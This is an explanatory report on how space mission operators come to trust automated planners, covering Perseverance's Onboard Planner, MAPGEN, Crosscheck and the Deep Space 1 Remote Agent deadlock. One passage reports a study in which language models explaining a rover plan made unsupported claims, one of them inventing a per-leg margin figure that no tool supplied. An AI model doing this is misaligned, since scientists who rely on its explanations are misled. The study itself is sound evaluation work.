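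A handful of interviews can reveal a problem but can't measure how common it is. If one experienced operator explains that the software has no access to changes in the commander's orders, its designers have to deal with that even if no other operator mentions it, but the interview is not evidence that most operators worry about it.

Anderson's survey reports percentages with a margin of error of plus or minus 17.6 percentage points. The formula for that margin applies to random samples, but the respondents volunteered, and Anderson acknowledges that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. One respondent had recently left a rocket company for the AI developer Anthropic. Every respondent wanted to help develop and train any AI they would fly with, as one would expect of people who volunteer for a survey about AI. If none of the 98 people who did not finish the survey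 felt the same way, the true figure would be 20 percent.

### What they would keep in human hands

| Group | What people should keep | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Space-robotics professionals (Smith and colleagues) | High-level goals, monitoring, and taking over after unforeseen failures | People can sometimes grasp a whole situation better, and failures in space are costly |
| MACHINA's developers and future users (Fitzgerald and colleagues) | Setting priorities and, for one operator, final approval of the schedule | People know about political events and changes in command that the software does not |
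| Astronauts and analog astronauts (Anderson) | Critical decisions, with a human override always available | Trust in AI is only moderate, and nobody can foresee every situation on the way to Mars |

The Space Force users were the most precise about what AI should and shouldn't decide. They were happy for MACHINA to work out which telescope should look where, but one said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself". The software already relies on an operator to enter an objective, such as keeping track of a satellite, which it then breaks down into what its designers call "intents", each consisting of a target and some constraints. Rover scientists can't state what they want that completely at the start of a day. Tracking a known satellite is a better-defined job than exploring Mars, so it may suit this kind of software better.

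Fitzgerald and colleagues count priority-setting among the tasks that people may refuse to hand over for cultural or ethical reasons. But interviewees' reason was that the software lacks information, which also limits programs that decide whether a person or an AI should handle a case. If that is the obstacle, people could hand over more of the task as the software learns more. An operator who could tell it about a political crisis in a sentence might let it suggest new priorities, though someone who objected on ethical grounds would still refuse.

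MACHINA's users also wanted to test a schedule before accepting it. One asked for a preview button that would play the schedule forward, because observations often failed for reasons that users could not see. Others wanted to know which objectives a schedule was based on and how much confidence the software assigned to it. Four squadron members sketched a display on a whiteboard, with a timeline showing successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Because missed observations are routine, the four wanted to set their own alerts for the few that mattered.

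None of the astronauts and analog astronauts who answered Anderson's survey preferred a fully autonomous AI. Across four scenarios, from routine checks to a hole in the hull, they most often chose an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision. They would accept very little risk of AI failure in life support, navigation or emergencies, but more in scientific experiments. In one scenario, 92 percent wanted the AI to be at least 99 percent free of errors. Even that might be too low for life support, because a system that made one decision a minute with 99 percent accuracy would still make about 14 mistakes a day.

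Up to 84 percent of respondents, depending on the scenario, wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable. Their written comments varied more. One person would be more comfortable with a system that demonstrably outperformed people, even if it could not explain every decision. Another suggested short explanations during an emergency and detailed logs afterwards. A third wanted engineers to freeze the AI before launch, so that the version on board would stay identical to the one on the ground and people could rehearse with it. A fourth wrote that current AI "will confidently tell you lies" and that a human crewmate who behaved that way would lose their place on the flight.

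Ground operators have raised the same objection to opaque software. Hülsmann and Förstner (2023) wrote in *AI-Based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust* that AI had not progressed beyond research in spacecraft operations, partly because operators without AI experience found it too complex to understand and trust. They were writing mainly about machine learning. Perseverance's team put the Onboard Planner into daily use that same year, but it relies on search.

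### Control that adds risk

People sometimes want control for reasons other than believing they will decide better than the system. One professional interviewed by Smith and colleagues said their company had let people abort an autonomous operation to build trust in it, although an abort at the wrong moment "could actually put the whole scenario at higher risk". The same person thought that people in the industry would want to feel able to take back control even when this made nothing safer. Another interviewee had given astronauts more to do than the system required, so that they would feel involved during a long mission.

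Some of the interviewees trusted operators less than they trusted the software. One worried about a person "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. But most of the interviewees build or sell autonomous systems, so they have reason to regard an operator's caution as a problem of perception. The airline pilots who were reluctant to use Daphne-AT said it was because they felt responsible for the outcome. One of Anderson's respondents, adapting an old IBM training manual, similarly said that a computer cannot make a decision because it cannot be held accountable. An override may still matter to the person who has to answer for a spacecraft's loss, even if it makes the spacecraft no safer on average.

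Cost also affects how much work is left to people. One interviewee compared developing autonomy to "spending $100 to save a nickel" and called people the cheapest computers available. Another took the opposite view, because a company that keeps people in the loop has to hire and train staff for events that rarely happen. Operators' preferences may therefore have little influence if they conflict with a mission's budget.

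Nearly all of Anderson's respondents wanted an override that would work at any time, but an abort can endanger the spacecraft. One manager considered, for each situation, whether the person or the system would have more information, and whether stepping in would leave the system unable to continue. Smith and colleagues propose that people and software check each other's decisions. For example, before a controller aborted a docking, the software could warn that the manoeuvre would use up the propellant needed for a second attempt, and leave the controller to decide whether to go ahead.

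## The Onboard Planner on Perseverance: how operators came to rely on it

Many of the people in those interviews were describing systems they had never worked with, whereas Perseverance's operators have depended on an onboard scheduler since October 5, 2023, longer than any other rover team. The Onboard Planner schedules when the rover wakes, warms its motors, drives and goes back to sleep, and nobody on Earth approves the final timing. The main accounts come from the JPL engineers who built, tested and deployed it. They are well placed to explain how it works, but they are judging their own project when they call it a success.

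### Fixed times and generous margins

Until then, operators had run every Mars rover from a master sequence, a list of commands that starts each activity at a set time. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) explains that the master sequence also fixed when the rover napped, when it woke and when its heaters came on. Operators had to choose these times before they knew how cold the morning would be or how long a drive would take. A motor that is too cold can't safely turn, and an activity that runs long can interfere with the next one, so operators assumed low temperatures and long durations.

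The rover therefore tended to finish early and wait for the next start time. This wasted energy because, as Reich and Chien (2025) point out in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, the rover uses more power just by being awake than its generator supplies. In the Curiosity campaigns that Gaines and colleagues studied, activities took an average of 28 percent less time than planned.

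### What the rover now decides

Operators now send a plan file that leaves most of the exact times open. For each activity, it gives an estimated duration and energy use, a window in which the activity may run, a priority, and any conditions involving other activities, such as taking a picture only after a drive has ended. The Onboard Planner's scheduler takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one in the first time slot it finds that breaks no constraint, allowing for heating and waking time.

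The scheduler never goes back to move an activity it has already placed. A high-priority image can therefore take a slot that would have fit two less important observations, even if the image could have gone elsewhere. JPL accepted this loss because the rover's main processor is weak (a modern phone has about 50 times its computing power) and must also run the software that keeps the rover safe. Without backtracking, according to Reich and Chien, the scheduler should finish in under 30 seconds, or a minute at worst.

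The other part, the plan controller, checks once a second whether the next activity can start. If the rover is idle and everything the activity depends on has finished, the controller can start it early. If a motor is still cold or the previous activity is running long, the controller can delay it. If the delay is too long, the controller removes the activity from the schedule, and the scheduler looks for another time within the permitted window. The scheduler also runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. On Mars, the scheduler has rerun between 5 and 55 times a sol, averaging about 16.

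*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives the example of SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for organic compounds in rock. SHERLOC has a minimum operating temperature and an ideal one. Under the old method, engineers combined a cautious temperature forecast with a cautious warm-up time, and SHERLOC was often above its ideal temperature when it began observing.

Suppose operators expect SHERLOC to take an hour to warm up and 40 minutes to make an observation. Under the old method, the heater comes on at 10:00 and the observation starts at 11:00, whatever the weather. On a mild morning the instrument is ready at 10:35, but it waits another 25 minutes while the heater uses energy. With the Onboard Planner, operators might instead allow the observation to start at any time from 10:30 to noon. At 10:35 the controller detects that the instrument is warm, the start window is open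 and nothing else is using the arm, so it starts the observation. SHERLOC finishes at 11:15 instead of 11:40, and the scheduler can use the 25 minutes to start a drive early, fit in another observation or let the rover sleep. If the rover senses in advance that the morning is mild, it can also switch the heater on later.

This works only if operators have marked the observation as flexible, and with SHERLOC they have reason to be careful. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists the instrument among the awkward cases because its allowable temperature range is narrow, so it does not tolerate flexible heating well. People who know the instrument still have to decide how much freedom to give the software.

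JPL calls the whole system, including the ground tools, "Simple Planner". Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) explain the name in *Simple Planner on Mars2020* by saying that this "is not an optimal planner". Its designers targeted the largest sources of waste and accepted that some time and energy would go unused.

### What earlier missions refused

JPL engineers had tried to put a scheduler on a rover before Perseverance. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) recall in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that they proposed two programs for the Spirit and Opportunity mission in 2007: AEGIS, which picks targets for the rover's instruments by itself, and CASPER, a scheduler. The mission approved AEGIS, which came into use in 2010, but turned CASPER down. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler and left it out, although that rover has used AEGIS since 2016.

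CASPER was already scheduling observations on Earth Observing One, a satellite that used it for more than 12 years. But nobody had seen it run a rover, and its good record in orbit was weak evidence of how it would perform on Mars. Reich and Chien note that the surroundings there vary more and that a rover's activities are harder to predict than an orbiter's.

Hazelrig and colleagues give no reasons for the two decisions. The harm a mistake could do probably played a part. If AEGIS picks a dull rock, the scientists lose an observation. A mistake by a scheduler that controls the heaters, the battery and the rover's sleep could leave a motor too cold to turn or the battery too low for the night. This would also explain why automated target selection was accepted long before automated scheduling, even though choosing targets seems closer to a scientist's judgement.

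Perseverance's managers had a stronger reason to accept the risk. Moffi and colleagues write that the mission had to get more done per sol than Curiosity, and an early analysis suggested that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols. Development began in 2016, and the plan was to start using the software 90 days after landing. But work stopped in April 2020, while the ground team was struggling to get its ordinary planning tools ready, and did not resume until May 2022. The mission first used the planner in operations more than two and a half years after landing.

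The delay gave the testers real plans, temperatures and battery readings to work with. By the time the main round of testing was under way, the team had run the rover for about 500 sols by the old method.

### Testing the software

Some of the assurance came from analysing the algorithm on paper. Engineers worked out how the scheduler's running time grows with the number of activities, and proved that it always finishes because each part has a limited amount of work to do. The proof doesn't show that the schedules are good, but it rules out losing a sol to a scheduler that never finishes. The engineers also replaced a numerical search for heating times with a table lookup, which takes the same short time whatever the input. They designed a refinement that would have let the rover react faster, but dropped it because the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing.

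The rest had to come from tests, which could not cover everything. A single plan has a huge number of possible outcomes because the day can change each time the rover reschedules. The testers therefore checked one capability at a time, such as waking up, sharing power or handling a failed activity. They also rewrote plans that Perseverance had carried out between about sols 100 and 600 so the new software could run them in simulation. Reich and Chien count 182 test cases, which turned up 59 problems. Heating was especially troublesome. By February 2025, they had counted six incidents with the planner in use on Mars.

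Simulations can't reproduce every quirk of real motors and heaters, so the team moved on to a nearly identical rover that JPL keeps on Earth. In July 2022 this rover carried out a plan that consisted mainly of taking images. In November it drove under the planner's control for the first time, and operators used the results to plan another sol. For two weeks in August 2023 they rehearsed the full process with normal staffing, deadlines and tools. The real mission was still running, so they had to rehearse on days when they weren't planning for Mars. Waldram reports that the rehearsal met every objective except one on heating, which it partly met.

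### Three trials on Mars

The team also tried the software on Perseverance itself, three times between May and July 2023. In the first trial, the planner had control for about half an hour, with dummy activities that moved nothing. It had to start some of them early or late, cut off one that ran too long, and hand back control. In the second, still with dummy activities, it put the rover to sleep, woke it, ran heaters and worked around communication windows. In the third, it ran the rover for a whole sol of real science and engineering.

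Engineers wrote these three plans well in advance and added them to the normal process. The trials showed that the software behaved on Mars as it had in the tests, but they could not show whether operators on an ordinary shift, with little time, would give it sensible instructions.

### Preparing the people

Before the planner came into use, over 150 mission staff completed a seven-session course with more than ten hours of material. It covered the science and engineering roles, preparing plans, assessing returning data and handling anomalies. From February to May 2023, developers also met the instrument teams every week to go through what would change for them.

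Scientists had worried that debugging the new software would take mission time away from science. According to Waldram, the developers told them that the planner adjusts times "but YOU still control when your activities are allowed to happen". The developers also promised that science would not suffer, and argued that saving energy would matter more each year as the rover's power source weakened.

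Operators may have come to rely on the Onboard Planner more through practice than through persuasion. COCPIT, the team's shared planning software, accepted time windows and constraints under both the old method and the new one. Operators began planning with them on August 25, 2023, about six weeks before the Onboard Planner took over, so they could learn to express a plan in constraints while the rover still followed fixed times. Copilot, the ground scheduler, uses the same algorithms as the Onboard Planner, so operators could also see the kind of schedule the rover would produce. Hazelrig and colleagues write that full trust "took giving time for operations leads to see how it worked for themselves".

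For roughly the first six months, each shift also had an expert on the planner, in a new role called the OBP Chair. The Chair checked the plan file before uplink, worked out afterwards what the rover had done, and answered colleagues' questions. Operators could therefore ask an expert when the software did something odd, which few participants in laboratory experiments on AI advice have been able to do. The team later divided the Chair's duties among existing engineering roles.

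Waldram compares the first release to an accordion because activities could stretch, shrink and start early or late but had to stay in order. This saved energy, but the planner could do little with the energy it saved. A second release, complete by May 2024, let the planner reorder activities within limits, extend drives and add optional observations when there was time and power to spare. JPL never switched on some of the software's other abilities, such as choosing activities according to how much data the rover could store, because their benefit did not justify testing them.

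Waldram says the team came to trust the system after the first release, when operators had got used to constraints, developers had confirmed that the ground software expressed them correctly, and the savings had begun to appear. He describes the feeling as "this thing works and it's better than what we had before". Operators' trust, at least for ordinary sols, plausibly grew because they regularly compared each plan with its outcome.

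### Two years of results

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), an October 2026 talk with the same title as the earlier one, gives totals up to December 2025. Together with the figures from the two 2025 talks, these totals show how the record has grown.

| | 29 January 2025 (Waldram) | 25 September 2025 (Chien) | December 2025 (Chien) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | over 700 |
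| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | more than 10 |

By March 2025, the team had not returned to the old method except for software updates, recovery from faults that put the rover into its protective "safe mode", and a period when the Sun lay between Earth and Mars. Chien reported in September that no anomaly had forced it to. One of the cores, from a rock named Cheyava Falls, contains possible signs of ancient microbial life. The rover collected it on sol 1215, during a three-sol plan under the planner's control. Scientists chose the rock, and the planner decided when the rover did the work.

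These totals include driving and drilling that the rover would have done under the old method too. Measuring the benefit requires an estimate of what would have happened on the same sols with fixed times. Moffi and colleagues estimate that the planner had added nearly 800 metres of driving by late 2024, usually tens of metres per drive and at most 75. That is a gain of around 6 percent, based on the 13 kilometres driven by the following January. This kind of estimate is fairly credible because engineers can compare a drive's actual start time with the one they would otherwise have had to set in advance.

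The planner also helped when activities failed. In its first two weeks of use, the rover twice failed to collect a core. On a fixed schedule, it would have stayed awake, heating equipment for work it could no longer do. The planner shut it down instead, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The team could try again without first giving up a sol to recharge. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, someone had predicted that the mission would "never do Sampling with OBP [the onboard planner]" because it was too complex and risky.

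In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that the rover had carried out 96 percent of its optional activities, which it should do only when there is time and energy left over. These added about 7.7 percent to the activities operators had asked for outright. The high completion rate suggests that operators were offering too little optional work, because some of it would regularly have failed to fit if they had offered as much as the rover could handle.

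Hazelrig and colleagues attribute the rover's surplus energy to the ground model that forecasts its power, which is still too cautious. Optional activities often run even when the model predicts that there won't be enough energy. Once the battery is full, the rover has to get rid of the surplus. Parjan and Gaines estimated in the early months that a fifth of the savings was wasted this way. Although the operators followed the planner every sol, they in effect relied on it too little, because their forecast underestimated what the planner could do. Waldram recommends adding more optional activities, letting the battery run lower and improving the power models.

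Planning has also become faster. By March 2025, shifts preparing a single-sol plan averaged under six hours, about an hour less than when the planner came into use. Waldram's average for planning in general, from two months earlier, was 6.5 hours, and the original goal was five. The planner's share of the improvement is hard to determine because the team was also gaining experience and improving its other tools.

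The same difficulty affects any comparison of the mission before and after October 2023. There was one rover and no control group, and nobody alternated between the two methods on similar sols. In *Roving on the Edge*, Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe other changes during the mission. From September 2024 the rover was climbing out of Jezero Crater on steep, slippery ground. In January 2025 wildfires near JPL halted operations for twelve days. In August a software update changed how the rover drives itself. Over the 15 months they cover, 25 people left the robotics team, more than half of its members, and because of budget cuts the mission replaced only 40 percent of them.

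In June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, a record for any Mars rover. Maimone and colleagues credit the operations team with making sure that the drive started as soon as the motors were warm and continued as late as possible. The Onboard Planner makes an early start possible, but a drive of that length also needs good self-driving software and terrain the rover can cross, so any estimate of the planner's share of the record would be a guess.

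JPL engineers could test the planner more fairly by taking plans it has carried out and simulating each one with fixed times and the temperatures the rover recorded. They did the reverse before the planner came into use, when they reran plans from a long drive in 2022 in simulation, with the planner in control, to see how much further the rover would have gone. Engineers from outside the project could check the result of the new test.

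Reich and Chien take the small number of anomalies as "validating the trust that operators have placed in this new system". A low failure rate is a reason to rely on the planner, but none of these accounts includes a measure of trust. Once the mission had adopted the new method, even sceptical operators had to use it. Continued use is therefore evidence that managers were satisfied and that operators' objections, if they had any, were not strong enough to reverse the decision. A questionnaire given to each shift before and after the switch would have revealed more about operators' attitudes, but it could not have separated the effect of the planner's reliability from that of training.

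### From setting times to stating intent

Operators still choose what the rover does. The engineers told their colleagues that users control the content of activities, "as always". When members of the planner's working group discussed whether it would replace people, one said, "Have to have someone to put intent into the system." Operators no longer work out one timetable that will still work after a cold morning and a slow drive. They now have to decide how far the day can depart from the plan and still be what they wanted.

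Operators can make one activity depend on an earlier one. They can require that the earlier activity succeeded, that it ended whether or not it succeeded, or that it either ended or was dropped from the schedule. Under the old method, they could not give the rover conditions like these. The choice of condition matters most when something goes wrong. In one test described by Parjan and Gaines, the third of five activities could run only if the first succeeded. The tester made the first one fail, and the planner dropped the third. The last two still ran, because each required only that the one before it had ended or been dropped. If the fourth had required the third to end, the planner would have dropped the fourth as well.

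With a master sequence, operators normally protected an observation by giving it an exact start time. With the planner, doing so can cause the observation to be missed, because a heated activity with only a few minutes' leeway may not run if the heater is slow. Chien explains that when the leeway is less than 15 minutes, COCPIT adds a dummy activity 20 minutes earlier so that the rover wakes and starts warming up in time. This uses energy, but operators don't have to learn how the heating software behaves. Hazelrig and colleagues concluded that automating such precautions was better than trying to train everyone to apply them in the same way.

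Scientists also had to decide how strictly their time windows should apply. When the ground software combined several windows into one, it at first allowed only the times that satisfied all of them, because the developers were afraid of breaking promises to the science teams and losing their trust. The teams found this rule too strict and, having seen its drawbacks, accepted a looser one that should still work 99 percent of the time. One scientist was won over, writing that "'optional' is our friend with OBP", after the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

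Hazelrig and colleagues believe that users already know what they want and that "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". This need not conflict with Chan and colleagues' account of intent forming in discussion, because the scientists and engineers have done much of their bargaining before anyone enters a window in COCPIT, and the planner receives only the outcome.

The team also limits how much the planner can decide. It could in principle choose between very different activities for a sol, but operators don't have time to prepare for all of them, so they don't write plans that could lead the rover to drill when they expected it to drive. Before uplink, they simulate the most likely course of events, having given up an earlier idea of simulating every possible one. They rely on these limits and the rover's separate fault protection to keep the untested possibilities from doing damage.

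In Klein and colleagues' terms, the planner is easy to direct in advance and fairly predictable, but it shares very little common ground with the people who direct it. It receives times, priorities and conditions, but not the reasons for them. Suppose scientists want a picture of an outcrop after a drive to help them decide whether to drill there, and the drive stops 30 metres short. If the picture only required the drive to have ended, the rover photographs whatever is in front of it. If it required the drive to have succeeded, the rover takes no picture, and the operators lose a view that might have helped them understand why it stopped. A colleague who knew what the picture was for could have turned the camera towards the outcrop.

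## How errors and disagreements with planning software are handled

When a human planner leaves a geologist's requested picture out of the day's plan, the geologist can ask why. Mars teams have wanted the same kind of explanation from software since 2004, when a program called MAPGEN began helping them plan daily activities for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

### An activity is missing from the plan

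Scientists on that mission asked for more than the rovers could do, so that no time or energy would be wasted. The tactical activity planner, the operator who ran MAPGEN, therefore had to leave some requests out. The same operator then had to present the plan at an approval meeting, defend it against criticism from scientists and engineers, and sign it off.

According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, operators rarely used the program's most powerful feature, a "plan everything" command, even though it produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible. The plans had no structure that a person could easily follow, which made them hard to explain at the meeting, and they often went against preferences that nobody had written into the program. Operators preferred to have MAPGEN fit in a few observations at a time, or to choose a rough time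 for one activity and let the program find the nearest time that worked. They ended up with similar plans, but they had seen each part being added and could explain why it was there.

Explaining why an activity was missing from the plan was harder. MAPGEN could display a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. Operators found this useful while editing constraints. During planning, however, the set could contain hundreds of constraints, because it also included the small steps within each activity and MAPGEN's own arbitrary choices about which of two activities should go first. Only the developers used it then, to debug the program. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the mission. They later found ways to combine related constraints, which typically made a set ten times shorter, but they warned that the summary might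 confuse people unless they could expand it again.

A readable nogood would still not have answered all of the operators' questions. To return control to the operator quickly, MAPGEN limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority. An activity could therefore be missing from the plan because it did not fit or because the search had stopped early. Operators also wanted to ask about trade-offs, such as what they would have to drop to drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not.

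*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that these lessons influenced the design of Curiosity's planning software. Hazelrig and colleagues write that its developers added a "Plan Advisor" in response to feedback from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

### How Crosscheck finds the obstacle

JPL engineers wrote a separate program, Crosscheck, to explain the schedules produced by Copilot, the ground-based scheduler for Perseverance. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) point out that an activity in the wrong place is usually easy to diagnose, because the schedule shows which rule is missing, but it is harder to work out why an activity was left out.

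Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards, so if an activity is missing from the plan, the cause must be its own constraints or something Copilot has already placed. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities, halving the range of possibilities each time, until it finds the point where the missing activity no longer fits. It then works out the times each constraint allows and looks for the smallest group of constraints with no time in common. If all the constraints share some time, Crosscheck reports what ruled that time out, such as too little energy, too much power in use at once, or a heater that may not run at that hour.

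Suppose operators want a two-hour drive at 10:00 and, with lower priority, a one-hour observation with the arm that may start between 12:00 and 13:00. The battery is at 70 percent at 10:00 and must not fall below 40 percent. Including heating, the drive uses 20 percentage points and the observation uses 15. The battery gains 4 points for every hour the rover sleeps. Copilot schedules the drive first, which leaves the battery at 50 percent at noon, and then tries to fit in the observation.

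| Observation starts | Battery before | Battery after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 50% | 35% | Too low |
| 13:00, after an hour's sleep | 54% | 39% | Too low |
| 14:00, after two hours' sleep | 58% | 43% | Enough energy, but outside the permitted start times |

Copilot leaves the observation out. Crosscheck would find that the observation fits without the drive but not with it, and would give the minimum battery charge as the reason. An operator could click a point on the energy timeline to list everything that had used energy up to that moment, with the largest user first. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the top three entries are heating for driving, for the arm and for the camera mast. The operators could allow the observation to start at 14:00 or shorten the drive. They could also give the observation the higher priority, but then Copilot would leave out the drive.

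A conflict over time would produce a different explanation. If the observation had to follow the drive, and the drive lasted until 13:30, the observation's permitted start times would pass before the drive ended. Crosscheck would list both constraints, the required order and the permitted start times. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the same two constraints block an activity. The paper was written when Copilot was already in daily use on the mission.

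With realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a minimal conflicting group of more than three constraints, compared with hundreds in MAPGEN. Some of the improvement comes from Crosscheck, which combines constraints of the same type before comparing them. Some probably comes from the simpler scheduler, which never revisits its choices and so leaves fewer steps to trace. The shortcuts that make Perseverance somewhat less efficient may therefore also make its schedules easier to explain.

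The developers tested Crosscheck with its future users every week and report that people could usually tell what to change from the notes alone. Terms such as "valid interval" were unfamiliar to those without a background in scheduling. The list of activities that used energy could also mislead, because it included some from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused a later shortage. Crosscheck did not recommend remedies. It could show that a drive and an observation would not both fit, but the geologists and rover planners had to decide which mattered more.

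### Whether a fluent explanation is a faithful one

A language model could put such findings into ordinary sentences and take follow-up questions. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, using a simulation inspired by VIPER, a NASA rover for exploring the Moon's polar regions. A search program chose three drilling sites and a route that the rover had to finish within 24 hours. The language model answered questions about the result, consulted mission documents and the planner's code, and could rerun the planner under different conditions, but it had no part in choosing the route.

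The researchers wrote 115 questions that a science team might ask. They measured faithfulness as the share of the answers' factual claims that the simulation data and tool results supported. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 percent with all its tools, so about one claim in eleven had no support. It scored 26.7 percent when it received only the question.

Most of the claims made by the version without tools were unsupported, but its answers still sounded competent. It scored 75.2 percent for relevance and 79.2 percent for using the mission's vocabulary, compared with the full assistant's 75.8 percent for vocabulary. A scientist could not have detected the unsupported claims by judging whether the answers sounded like a colleague's.

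Correct answers can also include unsupported details. When asked how much margin the plan had, GPT-5.4 correctly answered that the plan would take 20.15 hours and leave 3.85 hours to spare. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 added a breakdown by leg and stated that the third drilling leg contributed the largest share of the margin, 1.4 hours. No tool had supplied that number. Someone who checked only the total might well have accepted the breakdown too.

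Ho and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 was more faithful than Opus, since Opus scored 65.3 percent with its tools. The comparison is weak because each model graded the other's answers. Opus agreed with the researchers' own labels in 87.8 percent of a sample of 50 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers' labels only half the time, which was slightly worse than chance after adjusting for how common each label was. Because GPT-5.4 graded Opus, Opus's true score could be well above or below 65.3 percent.

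The assistant was consistent when it looked up a number or reran the planner, but not when it explained how the planner worked. When asked in several ways how the planner weighed the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly said that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. Operators most need help with these questions, because they can look up numbers themselves.

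Rerunning the planner is a sounder way to answer some of them. If a scientist asks why the rover doesn't visit the sites in another order, the assistant can rerun the planner with that order. In one such run, the route took 24.45 hours and exceeded the limit. The explanation then rests on a result that anyone can reproduce, much as Crosscheck's does. Scientists would be safer asking this kind of assistant "what would happen if" questions than "why" questions.

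A newer model might invent fewer figures, but the study did not test whether scientists would notice the rest. In Dutta and colleagues' spacecraft simulations, explanations raised people's trust, but the assistant's accuracy had no significant effect on it.

### Correct behaviour that looks wrong

Operators can also think the planner has made a mistake even when they get every activity they asked for. Hazelrig and colleagues expected this reaction from Perseverance's most experienced staff. A person planning the day would try to reduce heating and the rover's time awake, but the Onboard Planner isn't designed to find the best schedule. The engineers warned that operators might be surprised by how "dumb" it was.

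The engineers taught operators that, nine times out of ten, an activity would start as early as its window allowed, even if a later start would save energy. Operators can plan around this rule, so one who wants to wait for a warmer hour can open the window later. The engineers also automated some of this with ground software that looks for a more energy-efficient time within the operators' windows and passes it on in a form the rover can use.

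Other surprises were harder to turn into a rule. Engineers had to add workarounds for heating because of the rover's existing software and hardware, and these reduced the planner's margins, sometimes below zero. Operators could not see any of this, so it sometimes seemed to them that the rover "doesn't obey the laws of physics". The mission also used three different models of the rover's power and had not reconciled them.

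Waldram also describes how the planner keeps the rover's computer on when the battery is almost full, to stop the battery from charging past its limit. Operators used to saving energy by letting the rover sleep could easily mistake this for a fault.

Hazelrig and colleagues advised developers not to lie to users "(generally)" and to show them the system's biases so that users could work with those biases. But they also preferred to automate awkward cases out of sight instead of training everyone to handle them. These aims sometimes conflict, because hiding a correction makes an ordinary shift easier but leaves operators with less information when the correction itself causes trouble. The engineers acknowledge that these unfamiliar failures can unsettle experienced operators, who can't identify them as quickly as a simple command error or recover as easily. They think people tolerate this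 "sense of helplessness" only because the benefits are so large.

To limit surprises, the Mars 2020 team gave the planner less freedom at first. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that the ground tools added constraints to every plan to enforce the first release's fixed order, and also limited how far activities could move. This took extra development work, which the team thought worthwhile for the trust it built. Connell and colleagues write that gaining agreement on the new process and trust in it was often harder than developing the software.

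Teaching operators to expect strange behaviour can make faults harder to notice, because teams discover some faults when an expert is surprised. Someone who has learned to ignore heating that looks wasteful may also ignore it when the heating data are wrong. JPL's reporting system partly guards against this. Its category for trouble in flight covers incidents, surprises and anomalies, so an operator can file a report before anyone knows whether the software is at fault.

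Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 such reports. Waldram links 25 of them to the new way of planning, counting anything operators now do differently. The team caught far more of these problems on the ground than on the rover. An activity failed in six cases. Waldram attributes 3.5 of these to flawed heating data fed into the planner, 1.5 to the planner's software and one to a process on the ground, using halves where causes overlapped. The heating data came from new scripts whose output a person still had to check.

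### A deadlock on Deep Space 1

The best-documented failure of the planning software itself dates from May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent was controlling Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft for testing new technologies. Operators gave it goals, and it made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the team's account of what happened.

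The experiment began just after 11 a.m. on Monday, May 17. The team soon became worried because the planner was searching for its first plan along a different path than in ground tests. The plan turned out to be correct. The team later discovered that the spacecraft's file of asteroids to photograph differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

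At around seven the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The program seemed to have stopped executing the plan, but telemetry indicated that it and the spacecraft were otherwise healthy. The team used low-level commands to find out more about the program's state, then ended the experiment.

By late afternoon they had found the cause. Two parts of the program that ran at the same time were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. This could happen only if the two parts reached a certain point in the wrong order, and the code lacked the safeguard to prevent it.

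JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes a team member, Nicola Muscettola, who said that about 3,000 runs on Earth had never produced the bug. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs still has about a 5 percent chance of staying hidden through 3,000. Even at that rate, a deadlock in the first run in space would have been very unlikely, so conditions on board may have raised the odds. Muscettola thought the episode showed why the software needed testing in flight, while Nayak and colleagues saw it as a strong reason for research into formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code is correct.

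The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they also designed and tested a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30 percent of their objectives. The project's managers approved the experiment but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. The software therefore flew with a known fault, but months of tests suggested that the fault was rare, and the team had a procedure ready in case it came back. A patch could have introduced a new, unknown fault. For the same reason, the experiment's review board had become stricter as the flight approached, rejecting six of the last ten changes that engineers proposed.

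The second run, on Friday, met the remaining objectives despite another problem. Supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up.

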